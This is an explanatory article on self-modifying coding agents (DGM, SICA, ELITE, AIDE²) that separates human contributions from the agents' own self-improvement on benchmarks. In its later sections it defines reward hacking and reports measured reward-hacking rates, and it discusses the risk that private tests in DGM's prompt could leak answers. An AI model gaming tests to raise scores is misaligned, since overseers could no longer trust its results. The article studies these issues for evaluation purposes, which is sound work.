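# Human input in self-modifying agent runs: starting agents, instructions, pruning, repairs and disclosure

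## How a self-modifying agent run works and where people enter it

A self-modifying agent is a program that uses a large language model to rewrite its own code, prompts and tools, and then continues running in the rewritten form. Researchers have taken such programs through dozens of successive rewrites, scored the versions on a set of test problems, and reported the rise in score as self-improvement. People also contribute to that rise by writing the first version, wording the requests for change, setting the rules for keeping or discarding versions, fixing what breaks, and choosing which experiment goes into the paper. A rise from, say, 20% to 50% does not show how much of the improvement came from the program and how much came from its makers.

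### Base model, scaffold and agent

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a trained language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. In most of the runs covered here, the weights never change. A base model cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the code, prompts and tools that make this possible. It sends the model a prompt, carries out the commands in the reply, sends back the result, and repeats until the task is over. A coding agent is an agent whose tasks consist of changing software.

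A model's score can depend a good deal on its scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks on a benchmark of real software problems with an early scaffold based on text retrieval, and 28.3% with a later one named CodeR. *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark page from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that model performance rose significantly in February 2026 after the institute overhauled its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model may use. Human engineers therefore already find by hand the kind of gain that a self-modifying run is meant to find.

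Rewriting code is what a coding agent does all day, and most of it has nothing to do with self-modification. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, draw the line at reuse. A patch that repairs somebody's project changes the project. A change to the agent has to alter one of the agent's own components, stay in place, and affect how the agent handles later work. In their notation an update mechanism U takes the current agent A_t, the record τ_t of what it did and the feedback f_t on how that went, and produces a candidate:

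Ã_(t+1) = U(A_t, τ_t, f_t)

If the candidate is acceptable, it becomes the next agent, A_(t+1) = Ã_(t+1); otherwise the old agent stays, A_(t+1) = A_t. People can make decisions in every part of this process. Someone has to write the first agent and the first U, pick the tasks that produce f, and define "acceptable".

### One iteration, step by step

One example of this loop is DGM, the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It starts from one coding agent and has that agent and its descendants edit their own code. DGM is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so DGM relies on tests instead.

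Every version descends from the starting agent, a deliberately simple hand-written program with one tool for running shell commands and one for editing files. A separate program, the outer loop, stores usable versions in an archive and controls what happens next. One pass through the loop is an iteration, and a run is the whole process from the starting agent to the last version.

Each iteration begins with the outer loop drawing a parent version from the archive at random. The odds of being drawn rise with a version's benchmark score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has. Low-scoring versions still have a small chance of being chosen. The history of a run therefore looks like a tree, and the path from the starting agent to any later version is that version's lineage. In the run on SWE-bench Verified, one of DGM's two benchmarks, the best agent's lineage includes two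 versions that scored lower than their own parents.

Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, proposes one improvement to the parent. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and a change instruction, the text in which Zhang and colleagues spell out what sort of improvement they want. It writes the proposal as a GitHub issue, the kind of ticket that a software engineer would pick up.

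The parent then gets the ticket as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own. This step is why the system is called self-improving. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at editing itself. The edits in the SWE-bench run were familiar software engineering changes. The starting agent could only view or overwrite a whole file, while later versions could view chosen lines and replace a single string. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to select the best.

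The outer loop tests the new version on benchmark tasks, ten at first and more if the early results are good. It adds the new version to the archive if that version runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and discards it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues kept the outer loop fixed for the whole run, so the agents' edits never changed it.

Other systems carry out the same steps differently. AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), always edits the best version so far rather than drawing parents at random. It replaces that version only when a candidate scores higher on data hidden from the agent. A separate production agent, which engineers at the company Weco AI developed over two years, wrote the edits throughout the main run. In DGM the parent makes the edit itself, so the two systems have quite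 different amounts of human engineering inside the loop, though both are called self-improvement.

### DGM's results and their age

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, which professional developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and it solves the task if its changes pass tests it never sees. Polyglot consists of 225 difficult exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program, and covers six programming languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model usually gets a second attempt after seeing the failed tests, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one.

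Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best later version. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

The SWE-bench scores come from subsets of at most 200 tasks, since a test on 60 tasks cost about 350 dollars, and the outer loop compared versions on those same tasks. The Polyglot results show how this can inflate a score. On the 50 Polyglot tasks the outer loop used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the same best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not just easier. One would expect such a drop when an agent is selected through many noisy comparisons and then tested on tasks that mostly played no part in selecting it.

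These results are from 2025, and later base models score far higher. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the testing company Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%. The scaffold it ran in had one tool, while DGM's starting agent had two. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have little room left to improve.

OpenAI had already said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of progress at the frontier. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

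This damage matters less than it may seem for the question of who produced DGM's gain. The first and last agents used the same base model, with the same memory of the benchmark, and faced the same faulty tests. Neither problem directly explains the 30-point difference between them, although a better scaffold may well help a model use a fix it has partly memorized.

### Four points of entry

People can influence a run before it starts, set standing rules for it, intervene while it is under way, and choose what to report afterward.

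Before the run, people write the starting agent and the change instruction, pick the base model and the benchmark, and set the budget. Much of this appears in published papers, because nobody could describe the system without it.

People can influence a run without being present by setting standing rules, which are decisions made before the run that the outer loop applies in every iteration. For example, Zhang and colleagues had DGM check that each new version can still edit code. The outer loop can discard a version that fails this check without anyone having to look at it.

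An intervention is a human act during the run that changes the agent, the outer loop, the test or the set of surviving versions. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Hope, that had been talking with the public and rewriting itself for 161 days at the time of assessment. Operators can intervene through a separate channel that carries task assignments, the choice of models, budget controls and a stop command. Switching Hope to another model on day 90 would be an intervention, whereas choosing that model before day 1 would be part of the starting conditions.

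The boundary is not always this clear. People in Hope's public channels noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent traced the fault and installed a fix. No outsider touched the code, and Razzhigaev and colleagues stress that such reports are only advice, which the agent may ignore, but a person still found the bug. If a run's makers claimed a gain from self-improvement, a report like this would count as human help and belong in the record.

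Watching a run is not by itself an intervention. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' scores and code changes, which is consistent with their description of DGM's self-improvement as proceeding "without human intervention". But outsiders need an intervention log, a dated record of what people did to the run and why, to tell whether anyone did more than watch.

After a run, people choose what to publish. Srikanth and colleagues built their paper around an eight-day run of AIDE² that accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Two other complete runs of the same protocol accepted two and four. Seven would have looked typical if the paper had reported only the featured run, but it gives all three counts, so readers can see that seven was the highest and that the average was a little over four.

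Selection of this kind does not seem to have inflated DGM's reported score, at least on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues ran the system three times on that benchmark, which is far cheaper to run than SWE-bench, and got a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If that mean refers to the same 50 tasks, as seems likely, the 38.0% in their main results is below it. Repeating this check on SWE-bench would cost about 22,000 dollars per additional run.

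### The split between "zero-to-one" and "one-to-N"

In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) propose a simpler division of labour. People take the system from zero to one by supplying the first agent, the constraints and the measure of success, and AI then takes it from one to N by repeatedly producing successor designs. They apply this scheme to DGM as follows.

| Part | What it contains in DGM |
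|---|---|
| Human zero-to-one | Starting agent; its shell and editing tools; archive procedure; rule for choosing parents; staged testing; choice of benchmarks; sandboxing and oversight |
| AI one-to-N | Parents inspect their test logs, propose changes, edit their own code and create new versions; successful versions can become parents |
| Fixed boundary | The outer loop, which DGM does not modify |
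| Modified boundary | The agent's tools and workflows, including its editing commands, its handling of context and its way of generating patches |

The table lists nearly everything that existed before the first iteration, but it omits the change instruction, which people wrote and which shaped every proposal. People therefore contributed somewhat more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues also credit the parent agent with inspecting the logs. This is understandable, because the main text of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang and colleagues, says the same, but the paper's appendix assigns the diagnosis to o1, a second model that the run never modified.

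More seriously, Li and colleagues' scheme omits interventions during the run and the choice of which run to report. It puts the human contribution at the start and leaves the rest to the AI, and only the word "oversight" suggests that people were involved later. This is odd because their own definition of recursive self-design requires an AI-driven process to propose the changes and explicitly excludes "human-authored patches". If a researcher repaired a broken version by hand in the second week and the best agent descended from it, the repair would not count as self-design under their definition, but their table would have no row for it.

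Two questions remain open for DGM and any system like it. The first is how much of the reported gain is due to human steps across all four points of entry. Zhou and colleagues ask for comparisons between updated and frozen agents under matched conditions, on tasks that were not used in the updating. These comparisons can show whether the agent improved, but measuring how much people contributed would also require varying a human step while keeping everything else the same. The second question is what a run would have to record for an outsider to check the answer, since an archive of code and scores can show how each version differs from its parent without showing whether a person contributed to the difference.

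## The hand-written starting agent and its tools

Every version in a run descends from a starting agent that people wrote, so that agent is the first human input to examine. If it is strong, the final score includes ability that the run did not create, and a reader who looks only at final scores will overrate the run. Looking only at gains has the opposite problem, because a weak starting agent's score can rise a long way through easy changes that engineers already knew how to make.

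### DGM's whole-file editor

Zhang and colleagues kept DGM's starting agent "intentionally lightweight" so that improvement would show clearly. This suits a demonstration, because an effect is easier to detect when the starting score leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

The agent's shell tool runs any command and keeps its state between calls. The editing tool has three commands: `view` shows a whole file with line numbers or lists a directory, `create` writes a new file, and `edit` replaces the entire contents of an existing file. To fix one line in a 2,000-line file with this editor, the model has to write out the whole file again, which costs money and could break code that worked.

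People had more or less pointed out this gap in advance in the editor's description, which the model reads along with its task. The description ends with a warning that the tool does not support partial viewing or partial edits. Zhang and colleagues list the code changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, and two of the first three, line-by-line viewing and string replacement, remove these limits. The other of these three makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in all, if it has changed nothing or only test files.

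Neither editing feature was new. Anthropic had released a text-editing tool with both in October 2024, together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the base model of DGM's SWE-bench run. Even DGM's starting agent could already get around the viewing limit, because the description of its shell tool recommends the Unix command `sed` for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. Producing this working code without a person writing it is a real result, but the run mostly recreated standard features that had been deliberately left out of the starting agent.

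### The same two agents on other models

How much a starting agent limits a model depends on the model. After DGM's Polyglot and SWE-bench runs, Zhang and colleagues put other models into each run's starting agent and best evolved agent, without editing the agents further. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had made the edits and OpenAI's o3-mini had solved the test tasks. The SWE-bench run had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) for both.

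| Benchmark | Base model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
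| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0% on Polyglot, more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini. The evolved scaffold raised the Claude 3.5 Sonnet score by only 1.3 points, or three tasks out of 225, and added about the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Differences this small can easily arise by chance, since the standard error of a score near 33% on 225 tasks is about three points. Zhang and colleagues take the results as a sign that DGM's improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this conclusion well, but the two Claude results on Polyglot give it little support.

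The 14.2% starting score therefore reflects how badly o3-mini worked in this scaffold. It does not show that the tasks needed a better scaffold, because Claude solved more than twice as many of them with the original one. If the Polyglot headline had compared the same starting and evolved agents using Claude, it would have been a rise from 32.0% to 33.3%. A run that tested with Claude from the start might have found different changes that suited Claude, but the check covers only the agent that the o3-mini run produced.

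The benchmarks' tasks probably explain part of this. Most Polyglot tasks ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file, so an editor that overwrites whole files does little harm. SWE-bench tasks require small changes in large projects, where the same editor is a serious handicap. With the starting scaffold, all three models scored between 19% and 23% on SWE-bench, but with the evolved scaffold their scores differed by more than 26 points. The starting scaffold, rather than the model, seems to have limited the first scores.

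It is less clear what held o3-mini back on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although its run never tested any version there, so it recovered 14.7 of the 16.5 points. Some fairly general repair must account for most of the gain. The retry step is one candidate, because it would help a model much more if that model often stops before changing anything. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, but adding only the retry step to the starting agent would be an easy way to do so.

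### SICA's sub-agents, overseer and time limit

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) began with a much larger program. Its system, SICA, also edits its own code and keeps an archive, but it always has the best agent so far do the next rewrite. The starting agent has tools for opening, closing and overwriting files, running shell commands, doing arithmetic and summarizing the results of earlier versions. It also has three sub-agents, for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. The main agent calls a sub-agent like a tool, handing it a piece of work and getting back only a short result. This keeps the main agent's context, the text its model has to read at each step, from filling up during a rewrite that can take an hour.

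Another language model, the overseer, runs alongside the agents. Every 30 seconds by default, it reads a record of which agents are running and what they have done, and looks for loops, repeated work and drift from the task. It can send the running agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel it. A person supervising a run might do much the same, but Robeyns and colleagues built this supervision into the starting agent, so it counts as part of the run's setup rather than as an intervention.

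The SICA paper describes its starting agent in two ways that are hard to reconcile: as "the minimal code required to support initial self-improvement" in the caption to a diagram of the loop, and as "a sophisticated coding agent" in the main text. Each description fits part of the program, since the file editor was as crude as DGM's and could only overwrite whole files, but the code for dividing up and supervising the work was elaborate. A reader who saw only the diagram would think SICA started from a much simpler program than it did.

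SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a high of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total. The score was 47% after nine iterations, but 27% after thirteen, 53% after fourteen and 51% at the end. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the choice of the best iteration matters. The percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks (17% of 50 is 8.5), so they probably average repeated attempts or leave some tasks out.

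The other three benchmarks moved much less:

| Benchmark | Start | Iteration 14 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 53% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench, 50 competition-style programming questions | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| File editing | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Finding where code defines a name | 35% | 34% | 40% |

SICA and DGM both started with a weak editor that overwrote files, and both agents improved it early. Robeyns and colleagues write that overwriting files is slow and wastes tokens, and that SICA quickly built "smart" editing tools based on diffs and line ranges. In the ninth iteration, SICA added a tool that finds definitions by parsing the structure of Python code, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in that step.

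SICA's starting agent had sub-agents and an overseer but scored 17%, while DGM's had only two tools and scored 20.0%. The same base model did most of the work in both. The three-point gap means little because the tasks and limits differed, but the number of components is clearly not a measure of how strong a starting agent is.

One of those limits, the test program's cancellation of any attempt after 300 seconds, probably lowered SICA's first scores. Five minutes is short for a software task in a large project, and an agent that has to write out whole files uses up the time faster than one that can change a line. Better editing tools could therefore raise the score by letting the agent finish, even if it got no better at finding the fault. The average time per task fell from 130 seconds at the start to 117 in the fourteenth iteration, but that average covers all four benchmarks, and the change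 may be larger on the slow SWE-bench tasks. A single run of the starting agent without the limit would show how much of the 36-point rise depends on it.

The time limit also affects which agent makes the next rewrite. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a utility that combines the task score with cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

They halve U if the attempt runs out of time. An agent that completes a correct solution for $2 just as time runs out gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.70, halved to 0.35. An agent that gives a wrong answer after 60 seconds for $0.50 scores higher, with 0 + 0.2375 + 0.2, or about 0.44. A starting agent with a slow editor will therefore score badly on utility as well, and a faster editor is an obvious first improvement to find.

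SICA is also the clearest case of a strong starting agent leaving little room for improvement. In a separate experiment, Robeyns and colleagues tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini, which on its own scores 87% and 79% on these tests at its high effort setting. The complete starting agent averaged 76%, and later versions improved only slightly. In many attempts the main agent just passed the question to the sub-agent, so the ability came from a component that people had chosen before the run. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps added by the scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

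### Starting points in other systems

Some earlier systems began with tools built to change an agent. STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a short "seed improver" that asks a language model for several revisions of a program and keeps the best. The improver then works on its own code. Robeyns and colleagues point out that STOP works on algorithmic puzzles such as 3-SAT and is not a general coding agent.

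In ADAS, a 2024 system by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a fixed agent rewrites a different agent. It may edit only one function, using a special language designed to make prompting schemes easy to express. Gödel Agent, introduced by Xunjian Yin and colleagues in the same year, changes itself while it runs, but through dedicated tools for reading and adjusting its logic. DGM and SICA used ordinary file-editing tools instead. Human designers did more of the work before the first iteration in ADAS and Gödel Agent than in DGM and SICA, because they also decided which kinds of change would be easy to make.

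More recent starting agents score much higher, largely because base models have improved. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bases some edits on a single failed attempt, as DGM does, and others on a comparison between attempts. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, its starting agent solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 50.8% of 60 Polyglot tasks. The final agents reached 78.3% and 93.2%. An older method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 73.3% and 77.9% from the same starting agent with the same number of edits and tests. The shared starting agent cannot explain the difference between the two methods, but it can explain a good part of the gain that both achieved.

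Liu and colleagues' transfer tests repeat the pattern from DGM's Polyglot check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model than the Qwen one, solved 45.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the starting scaffold and 75.0% in the scaffold that had evolved with Qwen. The gain was 30 points with DeepSeek, compared with 10 with Qwen. A starting scaffold that suits one model reasonably well can badly hold back another, and a run with the second model will then show a larger improvement.

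### ELITE with a stronger starting scaffold

The direct way to measure the starting agent's influence is to run the same improvement process from different starting agents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its system, ELITE, produces seven separate edits of one parent, reads the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. ELITE checks that each new version runs but does not test it on benchmark tasks during the run.

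Most of the experiments start from a two-tool agent much like DGM's, again with an editor that overwrites whole files. The editor shows only the first 10,000 characters of a file, so an agent relying on it alone could not safely rewrite a longer file. For one additional run, Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. They scored the agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software tasks in large projects, and on parts of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

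| Starting scaffold and base model | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tool agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% to 85.6% | 64.0% to 73.3% | 64.0% to 69.3% |
| Two-tool agent, Qwen-3.7-Plus | 33.3% to 45.6% | 48.0% to 56.7% | 50.0% to 61.3% |
| mini-swe-agent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% to 83.3% | 70.0% to 78.0% | 72.0% to 78.0% |

The final scores in the top two rows are averages over three runs, and the bottom row comes from one. ELITE improved mini-swe-agent on all three benchmarks, so its gains do not depend entirely on a weak starting agent. But these gains were small, at seven more tasks on SWE-bench Pro, four on Verified and three on Polyglot. The bottom row also differs from the other two in both scaffold and model. Its rise on SWE-bench Pro is less than half the rise in the DeepSeek runs but about the same as in the Qwen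 runs, so the table doesn't show whether the better scaffold left less to gain. Running Claude Opus 5.5 in the two-tool agent, or DeepSeek in mini-swe-agent, would help separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

In a DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, most of the gain came from the first accepted update, which raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four further accepted updates added only 5.0 points. Six of the seven edits in that first successful round scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own. Because so many different edits each gained about 17 points or more, the starting agent probably had one or more basic faults. In the run that started from mini-swe-agent, the first accepted update gained a single task, and the score then rose more gradually, to 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth.

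Even mini-swe-agent may have been a weaker start here than its reputation suggests. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, which means it failed about 15 of 500 tasks. In this experiment, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-swe-agent failed 15 of just 50. Task selection could explain this only if nearly all of Opus 5's failures were among those 50. More likely, some limit or setting in the experiment lowered the model's score, in which case some of ELITE's gains in this run may have been easy too.

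### AIDE² and an agent that people tuned for two years

None of these comparisons shows how the evolved agent would perform against one that skilled people had kept improving. Weco AI's work on AIDE² includes such a comparison. Weco first published the result on 14 July 2026, according to *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post by Noqta, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. A longer paper by Srikanth and colleagues followed in September.

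The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified version of AIDE, an older agent for machine learning work. Srikanth and colleagues removed the parts specific to machine learning and kept the search procedure. AIDE₀ writes several draft solutions to a problem, repairs those that crash and refines the promising ones, always building on the solution with the highest score so far. A reviewer model reads the output of each attempt and extracts the score. The run therefore started with a complete search method supplied by people. Their simplification also left room for improvement, most obviously in the rule of always building on the highest-scoring solution, and the run's improvements included a new search policy.

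Several parts stayed fixed for all eight days. The agent under test always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the agent that wrote the edits always ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Each task had a set budget in dollars, which covered both the model's tokens and the cost of running its solutions, so an agent could not improve its score by spending more. The tasks came from machine learning, heuristic algorithms and the engineering of agent scaffolds. An agent's grade was its average score across these tasks on data that it never saw:

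g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

Here T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a returns for task t, and rₜ is the score of that solution on the hidden data. AIDE₀ had a grade of 0.703, and the last accepted version, AIDE₈₅, had 0.778. Weco's human-tuned production agent had 0.749 under the same conditions. AIDE₈₅ therefore passed the human-tuned agent, but 0.046 of its 0.075 gain over AIDE₀, or about 61%, was needed to match it.

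Grades on the tasks used for selection tend to flatter the selected agent, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Repeats per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimization problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning competitions | 22 | 3 |
| FML-Bench | Problems in machine learning research code | 18 | 3 |
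| WeatherBench 2 | Physics-based weather forecasting | 1 | 3 |

AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the human-tuned agent on all four. An intermediate version, AIDE₄₇, did better still on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. Both evolved agents made the same family of changes to the forecasting model in every repeat, while AIDE₀ and the human-tuned agent found a comparable solution at most once in three tries. These results are good evidence that the run did more than fit its own tests, although the weather evidence comes from a single task.

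The human-tuned agent is a demanding standard because it ranks among the strongest on FML-Bench. But it also wrote every edit in the run, so its two years of engineering went into AIDE² through those edits, even though AIDE₀ contained none of that work. The result shows that a well-built agent can improve a simpler relative until it outperforms the well-built agent on these tests. A crude agent attempting the same would rely on much less human work.

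### Gain over two references

AIDE² suggests a simple check for any result of this kind. Take the final score F, the starting agent's score S and the score H of a competent hand-built agent that uses the same base model and the same budget on the same tasks. Then calculate two gains:

gain over the starting agent = F − S

gain over the hand-built agent = F − H

The difference between them, H − S, is how far the makers could have raised the starting score by using a known design. It does not depend on what happened during the run. A large H − S means that the starting agent was weak for its time.

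DGM can be scored this way on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1 was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced. With the same base model, it solved 51.0% of the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. Reward hacking means raising the visible score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it on a separate set of programming tasks for graphics chips. In the table below, negative changes in the reward hacking rate are improvements.

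| Result | Start (S) | Final (F) | Hand-built (H) | F − S | F − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | +30.0 points | −1.0 point |
| AIDE², grade on selection tasks | 0.703 | 0.778 | 0.749 | +0.075 | +0.029 |
| AIDE², rate of reward hacking | 55% | 32% | 39% | −23 points | −7 points |

DGM gained 30 points on its starting agent and finished one point behind OpenHands. One point is two of the 200 tasks, so the two agents performed about equally well. A team that started with OpenHands would have had the whole gain on the first day. However, DGM got from a poor scaffold to a good one in about two weeks without people writing the changes, which is evidence about automating known engineering work. Evidence that a run can go beyond what engineers have already built requires a positive F − H, and of these two systems only AIDE² has one.

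DGM fares better on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues report that its evolved agent far surpassed Aider, a hand-built coding agent whose developers had tested it against this benchmark for over a year. However, Aider's developers normally allow it a second attempt, and this comparison allowed only one. That limit may have lowered Aider's score more than that of DGM's agent, which had evolved under the same limit.

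There is no result for another hand-built agent on SICA's 50 tasks with the same five-minute limit, so SICA can only be compared with its own starting agent, which it beat by 36 points. As a rough guide, OpenHands solved 53.0% of the full SWE-bench Verified with the model SICA mainly used, the same as SICA's best score.

Comparisons between agents need to control for budget as carefully as for model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DGM's better agents cost more per task than the starting agent, and they do not match spending between DGM and OpenHands. If the evolved agent spent more, its F − H at equal cost would be lower than −1.0. AIDE² avoids this problem on its selection tasks because every agent had the same dollar budget.

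The hand-built agent used for comparison also has to be good. ELITE's run from mini-swe-agent starts with a hand-built agent, so the final agent's gain on SWE-bench Verified is 8.0 points whether it is measured against the starting agent or the hand-built one. If the hand-built agent used for comparison instead scored close to the 97.0% that Claude Opus 5 scored on Vals AI's leaderboard, the final agent's 78.0% would be about 19 points short.

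## The instructions people write for each change

After writing the starting agent, people have to decide what kind of change a model should look for and describe it in a change instruction. In most systems, the outer loop sends the same instruction in every iteration, so one sentence in it can affect every version in a run. An engineer who knows that a certain edit crashes the agent can warn against it in the instruction instead of repairing the agent's code.

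A change instruction is usually a template of fixed, human-written text with gaps that the outer loop fills with material from the run, such as the agent's code or the record of a failed task. The fixed text sets a format for the model's answer, so that a program can extract the useful parts and pass them to the agent that does the editing. People therefore choose what material the model receives, what they ask it to do, and how much of its answer reaches the editing agent.

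### DGM's diagnosis prompt

Zhang and colleagues print the instruction for DGM's SWE-bench run in full. They call it a diagnosis prompt, because OpenAI's o1 has to work out why the parent agent failed a task before it suggests anything. Its parts come in this order:

| Part | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the agent | Main file, entry point, and folders for tools, prompts and helper functions | People |
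| Design advice | Six rules for good changes | People |
| Code | The parent's current code | Run |
| Request | One detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability | People |
| Record of a failure | Log, GitHub issue, the parent's attempted fix, the private tests and their results | Run and benchmark |
| Answer format | Five fields for o1 to fill in | People |

In the five fields, o1 summarizes what the parent tried, lists possible improvements, picks one, explains how to build it, and rewrites the plan as a GitHub issue. A program then passes only the plan and the issue to the parent. For example, if the log shows that the parent lost a function when it overwrote a long file, o1 might propose a command that replaces only a chosen passage. The parent would then get an issue asking for that command and add it to its own editing tool.

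The makers' experience shows most clearly in the design advice. According to this advice, which is given to o1, the agent already picks suitable tools well, so a change should not force it to use a particular one. Unusual tools may need an explanation in the agent's prompt. Tools should work in any GitHub repository and contain no file paths from a particular project. The advice forbids `while True` loops, which repeat until code inside them ends the loop, because the agent can get stuck in one. Before relying on helper functions, o1 should check how they work, and it should list new packages in a requirements file instead of installing them directly.

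Most of these rules steer the run away from edits that would break the agent or tie it to one project. Broken edits were common. Only 51.3% of the versions DGM generated on SWE-bench could still edit code. The share would presumably have been lower without the rules, but Zhang and colleagues do not report a run without them. The rule against forced tool use reflects a view about how good agents work, and it discourages designs that o1 might otherwise have proposed.

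Other sentences point toward particular improvements. The answer format gives better or new tools that work in any repository as an example of a general improvement, and it asks for changes to existing tools where those would be enough. The starting agent's editor came with a warning that it could not view or edit part of a file. If o1 was shown that warning with the rest of the code, as seems likely, proposing line-by-line viewing and string replacement was a small step. The prompt has no such hint about the run's other main changes, repeated attempts and a model that picks the best one, so those probably owe more to o1.

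The request for a single improvement makes each version easy to compare with its parent. If a version gained both a new editor and a retry step, readers couldn't tell from its score which one had helped. The request also rules out plans that are specific to one GitHub issue or repository. That rule is harder to follow, because o1 is given the record of only one failed task and has to guess which part of the failure would happen elsewhere.

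That record includes the private tests, which the parent never sees. o1 can therefore diagnose a failed fix much more precisely than it could from the log. But it could also put the answers in the ticket, and the outer loop may later test the new version on the same task.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized tests, and they add that the improvements often carry over to other tasks and models. The best SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on Polyglot, where leaked SWE-bench tests would hardly help, so outright copying is unlikely. Neither check rules out a milder effect, in which o1 favored improvements that suit the kind of test these tasks use. A second run without the private tests in the prompt would help show how much they contributed.

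### A bug fix in the Polyglot prompt

For the Polyglot experiments, Zhang and colleagues added a passage about tool definitions. A tool definition is structured text that lists a tool's arguments, their types, and which ones are required. The service that runs the model reads these definitions along with the prompt. If a definition breaks the service's rules, the agent may be unable to start any task.

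The passage deals with very specific mistakes. `required` must be next to `properties`, not inside it. Every property needs a type and a description, however short. o1 may use only arguments it has seen; for example, the list `edit_line_ranges` must not have the settings `minItems` and `maxItems`.

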